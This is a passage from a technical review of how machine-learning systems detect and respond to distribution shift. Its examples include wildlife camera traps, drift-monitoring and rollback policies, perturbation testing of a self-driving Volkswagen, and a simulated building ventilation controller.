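| WildFiT, responding to backgrounds only | 91.1% | 87.1% | 75.8% |
| Full WildFiT | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

The first row shows the danger of training a model on its own labels. The original model scored 70.0% without fine-tuning in a separate test on Serengeti S4, so the training probably made it worse. If a model mistakes hyenas for jackals in the new light, training on its labels reinforces the mistake.

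Correct labels helped surprisingly little because few animals passed the cameras and some species hardly appeared. The comparison also somewhat favours WildFiT, because the other methods received as many photographs as WildFiT collected backgrounds, but WildFiT can reuse each background for many animals.

Most of the later improvement came from responding to backgrounds. Some of it may reflect having more backgrounds, since the version with one training round had only 80. Rastikerdar and Guan compared backgrounds chosen by the change test with the same number chosen at random and found a difference of at most about 2 points.

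At one Serengeti site, WildFiT checked the model's accuracy nearly 1,000 times in 37 days of photographs and retrained it seven times, so by its own estimate more than 99% of the detected changes did no harm. Each training round took 3.1 minutes on average on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer with a graphics processor, while animals arrived about every 22.5 minutes. Each training step takes 34 times as long on a cheaper Raspberry Pi 5, so a round would take an hour and three quarters.

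The system used 11.2 watt-hours over the 37 days, about half of it for the seven training rounds. Rastikerdar and Guan point out that three AA batteries hold this much energy. But the system's average power was only 13 milliwatts, so the figure must assume that the computer is off nearly all the time. Fine-tuning draws about 15 watts, which is a heavy load for three AA batteries.

### Fog, dirt and passing storms

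WildFiT assumes that a change in conditions alters the background but not how the animals look. This is reasonable for brown grass or fallen leaves, but wrong for fog, which also lies between the camera and the animal. An animal cut out of a clear photograph and pasted onto a foggy background looks as if it were standing in front of the fog. The model may recognise it easily and pass the accuracy check, yet fail to recognise real animals in the fog. Mud on the lens causes the same problem, because the pasted animal covers the mud.

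The test for a changed species mix has a different weakness because it uses the model's own predictions. If poor light makes the model misclassify wildebeest as buffalo, WildFiT counts more buffalo and adds more of them to the next training set. The labels on the pasted animals are still correct, so this error does less damage than training on wrong labels, but it shifts training towards a species that may not be there.

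A storm would probably count as two changes, one when it begins and one when it ends. In Rastikerdar and Guan's tests, any drop in estimated accuracy started fine-tuning, so the model could adapt to rain that was about to stop. WildFiT partly protects against this by storing up to 400 backgrounds, most of them from before the storm, and by waiting two days after a training round before checking new backgrounds again. The published accuracies are averages over whole sites, so they don't show how well the model works in the days after a storm.

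### Testing whether errors have increased

Standard tools for detecting distribution shift don't measure harm either. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to two others. On one, accuracy fell from 98–99% to 84–91%. Tests that compared groups of 16, 32 or 64 images with the original collection generally detected the shift more often when the groups were larger. The measured computing times don't include the time spent waiting for images. At one animal every 22.5 minutes, a camera trap would need 24 hours to collect 64 animal photographs.

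Detectors that check each image separately took less than 4 milliseconds but distinguished the collections poorly. At the setting that caught 95% of the shifted images, their false-positive rate was 83% to 88% with the smallest classifier. The collections also differ in place, camera and season, so the experiment can't show how the detectors would respond to weather alone.

A more direct approach is to estimate the error rate itself. This normally takes many labelled examples, which are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct labels with many labels supplied by a second model. Their estimate of the current error rate can be written as

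A + η(S − B).

A is the error rate on the examples with correct labels. B is the error rate on the same examples, measured against the second model's labels instead. S is the error rate on a larger set without correct labels, also measured against the second model's labels. η controls how much weight the second model gets.

Suppose a biologist labels 50 photographs and finds that the deployed model got 9 wrong, so A is 18%. By the second model's labels, it got 5 of those photographs wrong, so B is 10%. In 1,000 other photographs, the error rate by the second model's labels is 12%, which is S. With η = 1, the estimate is 18 + (12 − 10) = 20%. The formula adds 2 percentage points because B is lower than S, which suggests that the biologist's 50 photographs were slightly easier than usual.

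The second model's mistakes don't bias the result if both sets of photographs come from the same conditions, because B and S then have the same expected value and their difference averages zero. A poor second model only makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues therefore set η from recent data, raising it when the second model's errors correlate strongly with the true ones. If the two are unrelated, the best η is zero and the monitor uses only the correct labels.

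The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the error rate under the original conditions by more than a set tolerance. For example, if the upper bound is 12% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the limit is 17%. An average error rate of 20% with a margin of 4 points gives a lower bound of 16%, so the alarm does not sound. If the average stays at 20% while more data cut the margin to 2 points, the lower bound rises to 18% and the alarm sounds.

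Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. WildFiT's background test has no such limit. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated 1,000 times on unchanged scenes, would raise about 50 false alarms. This is one reason WildFiT needs its accuracy check.

One experiment gradually added noise to small photographs and monitored a classifier using one correct label and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the correct labels at about step 800, so the second model shortened the delay by about a fifth. A monitor with no correct labels never raised the alarm in the period tested. These runs allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delay.

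The monitor averages the error rate since deployment, so storms barely affect it, but it is slow to detect a new season. Suppose a camera has had a 10% error rate for a year and the limit is 15%. A two-day storm that pushes the rate to 30% raises the average only to 10.1%. If a new season keeps the rate at 30%, the average takes about four months to reach 15%, even if the error rate is estimated perfectly. Engineers could restart the average every month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

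### Retrain, alert or roll back

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) propose a rule, called RAR, for choosing among these three responses after an alarm about rising errors. They use "drift" to mean a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

| Situation | Response | Cost relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detected, at least 70% of the training labels available, accuracy down by 5 points or more | Retrain, then try out the new model | 1 |
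| Drift detected, but too few labels or too small a loss | Alert a person and keep the current model | 0.05 |
| New model does worse in its trial, or the input data look corrupted during it | Roll back to the old model | 0.2 |

The new model handles a fifth of the cases in the first stage of the trial and all of them in the second, and the old model can be restored throughout. To pass, the new model must be right more often than the old one, by a set margin, on the cases where only one of them was right. After a rollback due to corrupted data, RAR blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row have clean data or a time limit expires.

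Sadeghian and colleagues score a policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. If each retraining counts as 100 errors, a policy with 9,000 correct predictions, two retrainings, four alerts and one rollback scores 9,000 − 200 − 20 − 20 = 8,760.

They compared RAR with six other policies on 13 streams of data, such as flight delays and electricity prices. When each retraining counted as one error, simpler policies that retrained at fixed intervals or whenever a detector signalled drift had the best average score on every stream. When each retraining counted as more errors, RAR beat both these policies and never retraining on four streams. On a stream about forest types, for example, it did so when each retraining counted as between 146 and 1,706 errors. Above that range, never retraining was better.

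The safeguards often did more harm than good. Removing the trial stage, and with it every rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams at the lowest of these prices. The trial had rejected or delayed many new models that would have helped. However, before a real change had happened, RAR retrained only an eighth to a third as often as the policy that followed the detector.

None of the 13 streams contains images, but three include an environmental change. Those three come from an optical sensor that identifies mosquitoes by the light their wings block. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains how the researchers kept the insects in chambers at 20 to 40 °C, because temperature alters how fast they beat their wings. They then ordered the recordings so that the temperature jumped, shifted gradually or rose and fell in cycles, and didn't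 give the model the temperature. A fourth stream uses 50 years of weather readings to predict rain, but there the model predicts the weather, which doesn't disturb its input.

This table gives RAR's score on the mosquito streams minus the score of each simpler policy, with retraining priced at one error.

| Temperature | Recordings | Against retraining at each detection | Against retraining at fixed intervals |
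|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps | 355,275 | +2,769 | −4,329 |
| Gradual change | 143,323 | −8,818 | −18,609 |
| Repeated cycles | 452,044 | −19,094 | −44,630 |

RAR did best when it had time to finish responding to one change before the next. Detecting a change, waiting for labels and completing the trial takes about 6,390 cases, and the sudden jumps were at least 25,497 cases apart. In the cycles, the temperature kept changing. A camera trap that sees one animal every 22.5 minutes would take 100 days to collect 6,390 cases, and the season might be over by then. It would need much shorter trials, which would provide less evidence for judging each new model.

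Sadeghian and colleagues treat retraining as 20 times as burdensome as an alert. For a remote camera, the alert may be the greater burden, because it may send someone on a long drive, while retraining takes a few minutes of computing.

### Corrupted data and the return to normal

Sadeghian and colleagues hold that a model should not adapt to corrupted input. RAR detects corruption by checking whether any measurement freezes or moves far outside its usual range. A similar check on a camera's brightness and contrast would probably class thick fog as corruption and block retraining. That would be right if the fog lasted only a morning, but a camera in a valley that is foggy all winter should retrain on foggy images.

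In one test, the researchers corrupted flight data too subtly for these checks to detect, so only the trial stage could catch the damage. RAR rolled back new models as intended, but out of 539,383 cases it made about 26,000 fewer correct predictions than the policy that retrained at every detection. The researchers attributed this partly to RAR's smaller training sets and to the type of model. Retraining during corruption therefore did less harm here than they had expected.

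There is better evidence for ending the block on retraining early, though it comes from a test designed to need this feature. Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted 2,266 cases, left 500 clean and then introduced a real change. In all 30 runs, a version with a fixed block of 5,000 cases still could not retrain when the change came, while RAR had already ended its block. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the version with the fixed block. An earlier test had shown no difference because the timing of the rollbacks never left one version blocked and the other free to retrain when a change came.

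### Recognising a change without knowing the correction

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) studied a simulated two-legged walker whose controller uses only camera images. Making the walker's torso three or five times heavier cut its score to about 26 out of a maximum of 1,000. A detector distinguished normal walking from walking with a changed torso weight almost perfectly, even for weights it had never encountered. But it could hardly distinguish one changed weight from another, and its signal didn't indicate which joint should move differently or by how much.

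Zhao tried several ways to act on the detection. Fine-tuning the controller lowered its score in normal conditions by 20 points in one set of runs and 50 in another. A single learned correction, applied in all conditions, lowered it by 410. The best method left the controller unchanged and trained a separate correction for each torso weight, which the system applied only when it recognised that weight. This did no clear harm to normal walking, but it raised the score with a heavy torso by only 5 to 8 points, so the walker still barely walked. When Zhao weakened the walker's motors instead, a correction trained for that change appeared to make performance worse.

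These changes were to the body, not to the light or weather, and the scene looked nearly the same throughout. A camera trap has a similar problem when its pictures turn pale, because the cause could be morning mist, dust on the lens or grass bleached by the dry season. The camera should wait for the mist to clear, someone should wipe off the dust, and only the bleached grass needs retraining. WildFiT's background test could give the same signal for all three. The duration of the change would help identify mist, but dust and dry grass can both persist for months.

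In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does much of the work of detecting problems, but finding the cause and responding still depend heavily on staff. Of the 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, as Rastikerdar and Guan did with archived photographs. Only nine evaluated monitoring on a system in live use.

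## Testing the whole loop: a driving system and a building

A driving model needs both an offline test, which scores it on recorded data, and a closed-loop test, in which its outputs drive the car and so affect its later inputs. The offline test can't show how a steering error changes the next picture the car's camera takes. Archived photographs are enough to test a wildlife camera's labels, because mistaking a zebra for a wildebeest does not affect later pictures.

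Tests on recorded data and tests with the model in control can disagree even in good conditions. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two driving models with similar errors on recorded data, one of which crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), whenever the two tests disagreed, the model had passed offline but failed in control of a car, because small errors accumulated until the car left its lane. Two experiments from 2026 test how well errors on perturbed data predict harm, one with a real car and the other with a simulated building.

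### A Volkswagen on a public street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a Volkswagen Passat with five cameras and three lidars. They drove it at 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane.

The car ran two driving systems. In one, a neural network trained on 150 drives along the same street turned each camera image directly into a steering command. The other grouped lidar points into boxes around objects, and separate software planned a path past the boxes.

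The researchers had 41 perturbations for the camera, each at five intensities, and 31 for the lidar, each at three. They tested them in three stages:

1. They perturbed a 128-second recording and measured how much the model's outputs changed.
2. They replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to check that each perturbation ran fast enough.
3. They perturbed the live sensor data while the car drove itself.

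The second stage dropped fog from the camera system's driving tests because simulating it took 288 milliseconds per image, and the limit was 33. Two lidar snow simulations took 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote faster approximations, in which a lidar point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd) and false points appear close to the car. With α at 0.05 per metre, 61% of the points survive at 10 metres and 14% at 40 metres.

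In the third stage, they started at the highest intensity and lowered it after each failure. They recorded how much of the route the car completed, how it failed, how far it strayed from its normal path and how steady the steering was. The 119 drives average about one per combination of perturbation and intensity, so any single result could be due to chance.

### Large errors that passed and small errors that failed

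The table shows seven of the camera perturbations. The offline error is the squared change in the steering-wheel angle (in radians), averaged over all five intensities. An error of 0.80 corresponds to a typical change of 51 degrees, and 0.10 to 18 degrees.

| Simulated perturbation | Offline error | Drive at the highest intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too erratic to start |
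| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed |
| Drawn-in edges | 0.65 | Completed |
| Evened-out brightness | 0.65 | Completed |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Steered too sharply |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Steered too sharply after 72% of the route |
| Filter that keeps only fine detail | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |

An average squared error leaves out the direction of the errors and cannot show how the model would respond once the car had strayed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an offline test scores a model only in situations the expert driver reached.

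Suppose that every second, a perturbation pushes a car 10 centimetres to the right and the model corrects a share of the existing offset. An offline test would give the same error for every row, because the recorded car is always where it should be.

| Share of the offset corrected each second | Offset after 10 s | Offset after 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 10% | 0.65 m | 0.88 m |
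| None | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| −20% (the model steers further away) | 2.6 m | 18.7 m |

A larger error can also do less harm. If the push were 50 centimetres but alternated between left and right, a car that corrected half its offset would soon swing only about 33 centimetres to either side.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the growth in the last row can happen even in a machine that damps disturbances by itself. They construct cases in which a controller imitates an expert almost perfectly on the expert's own data, yet its error in use grows exponentially with the length of the run. In their simulation of one such case, applying no control eventually worked better than any of the learned controllers. They also prove that simple imitation avoids most of this growth if the expert's demonstrations cover a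 wide enough range of situations.

The Volkswagen's drives only partly fit the idea of gradual build-up. With simulated sun glare, the car strayed an average of 0.83 metres from its path in the drive it completed and 0.95 metres before its failures. With parts of the image blanked out, the figures were 0.75 and 0.91 metres. But with pixelation and the fine-detail filter, the car was no further from its path before failing than in the completed drives. Those failures were more sudden, although the measurement leaves out the last five metres (0.9 seconds of driving) before each failure.

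Many of the camera failures clustered around the turns in the middle of the route, where vehicles were parked beside the car. A steering error that does no harm on a straight, empty road can cause a collision there.

Completing a drive did not guarantee steady steering. With evened-out brightness, the steering was the jerkiest of any completed camera drive, nearly five times as jerky as in the smoothest.

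### Lidar failures at the lowest intensity

For every camera perturbation tested on the road, the car completed the route at one or more intensities. It failed at every intensity for six of the 20 lidar perturbations: the fast approximations of fog and rain, a misalignment of the points and three kinds of noise.

In offline tests, the researchers measured what percentage of the objects detected in clean data the system still detected in corrupted data. With impulse noise, it still detected 96% of them, yet the car failed at all three intensities. When points were randomly removed, it detected only 74%, but the car completed the route at the highest intensity.

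Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that vehicles briefly vanished from the lidar system's output, and they suspect that this disrupted the path planner. An average detection rate doesn't show how long such gaps last. The recording contained five scans per second, so 20 seconds of driving gives 100 scans. If a parked car is missing from six of them, the detection rate is 94% whether those six are scattered or consecutive. The planner may hardly react to scattered misses, but six consecutive misses remove the parked car from its input for 1.2 seconds, in which the Volkswagen travels 6.7 metres.

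That was also the lowest share the researchers measured for vehicles within five metres. But they give this figure only for completed drives, so it cannot confirm what went wrong in the failed ones.

The test equipment may have contributed to some failures by causing a delay. Adding noise to the points on nearby vehicles took about 110 milliseconds per scan, during which the car moves 60 centimetres. But delay alone does not explain these failures, because cutting regions out of the scan took just as long and the car completed that drive.

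### How well offline error predicts failure

The rank correlation between offline error and failure in the car was 0.56 across the camera perturbations and 0.40 for the lidar's lost detections. A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Offline error is therefore a useful hint, but a poor way to decide which perturbations are safe to leave out of road tests.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that the five worst camera cases offline did not overlap with the five worst in the car. This comparison is less informative than it looks. If they drove each combination once, about three dozen combinations tie at a failure rate of 100%, and which five count as the worst depends on how the researchers broke the tie.

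A better offline measure might help. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for driving models on unperturbed data. Distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with the models' scores in closed-loop simulation. A score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort had a correlation of 0.90 with those closed-loop scores across eight models.

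Even that score ranked SafeDrive, a very cautious model, too high. SafeDrive came third offline but fifth when it controlled the car, where it lost points for driving too slowly. Nobody has shown that the better score would also predict which perturbations cause failures.

### Fine-tuning for real weather

Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one perturbed copy of each training image, choosing the perturbation and intensity at random, and fine-tuned the camera model on the originals and copies together. They drove the original and fine-tuned models along the whole street three times each in five real conditions.

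| Real condition | Original: completed | Fine-tuned: completed | Original: average deviation | Fine-tuned: average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 m | 1.02 m |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 m | 1.21 m |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 m | 1.34 m |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 m | 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 m | 1.47 m |

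In the four bad conditions, the fine-tuned model completed all 12 drives and the original completed one, a difference too large to be luck. The fine-tuned model also drove slightly better than the original in normal conditions. The drone detector in the first section, by contrast, lost some accuracy on clear images after training on fog.

Three successful drives do not establish a low failure rate. A model that fails on 63% of drives would still complete three in a row about once in 20 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drives fail, engineers would need 299 drives without a failure. Training and testing also took place on the same street, although in different seasons and with different parked cars.

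The original model completed its drive with simulated raindrops at the highest intensity, but it failed all three drives with real raindrops, after 35% to 61% of the route. The simulated drive used a shorter part of the street, which may explain some of the difference. The simulated raindrops were probably also too mild, like the simulated darkness in the robot-arm trials. Simple simulated perturbations were therefore more useful for training the model than for testing its safety.

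### A building with drifting sensors

A ventilation system has more time than a driving system to recover from a wrong decision. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulates 20 zones of a building for 30 days. Every 15 minutes, a controller raises the ventilation in a zone by 80% if the carbon dioxide (CO₂) there has reached 1,000 parts per million (ppm).

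The simulation keeps the true CO₂ level separate from the sensor's reading. A benchmark controller receives the true level, and its decisions count as correct. All controllers run under the same occupancy, weather and sensor errors, so any difference in the outcome comes from their decisions.

Saad Saoud compared three practical controllers with this benchmark. The plain one uses the latest reading. The filtered one uses the median of the last three readings. The fault-aware one also rejects implausible jumps and falls back on the number of people in the zone when it has no usable reading.

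The sensor error wanders at random, by about 6 ppm a day at the normal level of drift and 48 ppm at eight times that level. If the daily changes are independent, the typical error at the higher level reaches about 260 ppm after 30 days. The filtered and fault-aware controllers gave nearly identical results, so they share a column.

| Measure | Plain | Filtered and fault-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, normal drift | 2.6% | 6.3% |
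| Wrong decisions, eight times normal drift | 7.0% | 8.6% |
| Comfort lost, normal drift (out of 100 points) | 0.001 | 0.107 |
| Comfort lost, eight times normal drift | 0.076 | 0.183 |

The median filter caused extra errors because it reacts late. If the last three readings are 940, 990 and 1,040 ppm, the plain controller raises the ventilation at once, but the median is still 990, so the filtered controller waits another 15 minutes. When the level falls, the filter keeps the ventilation high for too long. It also does little against drift, which shifts all three readings together. When Saad Saoud added the fault-aware controller's other two features to the plain controller separately, they hardly changed its decisions at normal drift, so nearly all the extra errors came from the median.

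A separate set of tests combined drift of up to four times the normal level with up to 20% missing readings. None of the 48 combinations of controller and conditions crossed any of the limits Saad Saoud had set beforehand for material harm, which were 10% wrong decisions, a change of 2 percentage points in the time spent above 1,000 ppm, and 1 point of comfort.

The limit on CO₂ was fairly loose. Compared with never raising the ventilation, controlling it with perfect readings cut the time above 1,000 ppm by only 7 percentage points, from 48.2% to 41.3%. A controller could lose more than a quarter of that benefit and still meet the limit. The plain controller lost almost none of it, even at eight times normal drift.

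### Why the building absorbed its errors

In the simulation, CO₂ moves 28% of the way towards its new equilibrium in each 15-minute step. Suppose a zone would settle at 1,200 ppm with normal ventilation and at 853 ppm with the boost. Missing the boost for one step leaves the level 98 ppm higher than it would have been. If the controller then makes the right decisions, the difference shrinks to 26 ppm within an hour.

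Most wrong decisions also happen near 1,000 ppm, where a short delay matters least. Needless and missed boosts partly cancel out in their effect on energy use. At eight times normal drift, the plain controller boosted needlessly in 4.1% of its decisions and missed a needed boost in 2.9%, but energy use rose by only about 0.3%.

The car has less protection than the building. If it strays from its path, the camera gets an unfamiliar view, which can cause a larger steering error. A collision ends the drive, and good decisions later cannot make up for it, so an average over the whole route would be a poor measure of danger.

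The building might not tolerate a sensor with a constant error. If a sensor always read 150 ppm too low, ventilation would increase only when the zone reached 1,150 ppm, and an average over 20 zones could hide this. Saad Saoud did not test constant errors and recommends doing so next.

Saad Saoud also did not calibrate the simulation to a real building, and the simulated CO₂ level was sometimes extreme. In the basic version, it was above 5,600 ppm for 1% of the time. A sensor error rarely changes the decision when the true level is that far from the threshold. Wrong decisions could be much more common in a real building whose CO₂ stays close to 1,000 ppm.

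The car study benefits from real physics, but it covers only one vehicle, one street, one low speed and two driving systems. It shows that small offline errors can precede failures. We cannot assume that its failure rates apply to motorways or larger driving models, or that the building's 7% applies to other controllers.

### What a test should record

Neither experiment covers the whole sequence from the start of a perturbation to the return to normal. The table lists what a full test would need.

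| Measure | Car study | Building study |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the change to its detection | No monitor tested | Not measured |
| Time from detection to action | Not measured | Fixed at one 15-minute step |
| Misses | Lost lidar detections | Missed boosts |
| Needless interventions | Not measured | Needless boosts |
| Physical outcome | Completion, type of failure, deviation | CO₂, energy, comfort |
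| Recovery after the change ends | Not measured | Not measured |

The two times need separate entries because they are shortened in different ways, as with the intervals NHTSA requested from Tesla. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes tests in which researchers injected faults into a self-driving car. In one test, the car had stopped 1.07 seconds after its safety software detected the fault. Detection could take longer when a fault grew gradually, as fog and dirt often do.

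A test can detect needless interventions only if it includes drives without a perturbation. For their runway monitors, Dario and colleagues count needless interventions as well as the dangerous images that a monitor rejects or accepts. But they judge each image separately, so their scores cannot show whether a rejection came in time or what the aircraft did next.

To measure recovery, engineers have to remove the perturbation during the run and time the return to normal. They should also repeat each run without the perturbation, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. Saad Saoud could match the conditions exactly in simulation. On a public street, the nearest equivalent is to alternate runs with and without the perturbation within a short period, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their original and fine-tuned models.

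Regulators already require part of this. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and in real-world trials, and monitor performance after deployment.

The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require a car to recognise when rain, fog or poor light exceeds its operating domain and to stop safely. It may drive on only after a check confirms that the cause has gone. The car must log when the stopping manoeuvre begins and when it reaches a safe state, but it does not have to log when the rain, fog or poor light began. Each time stamp may also be off by a second in either direction, so an interval between two entries can be wrong by up to two seconds, which is longer than the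 1.07-second stop in the fault-injection test.
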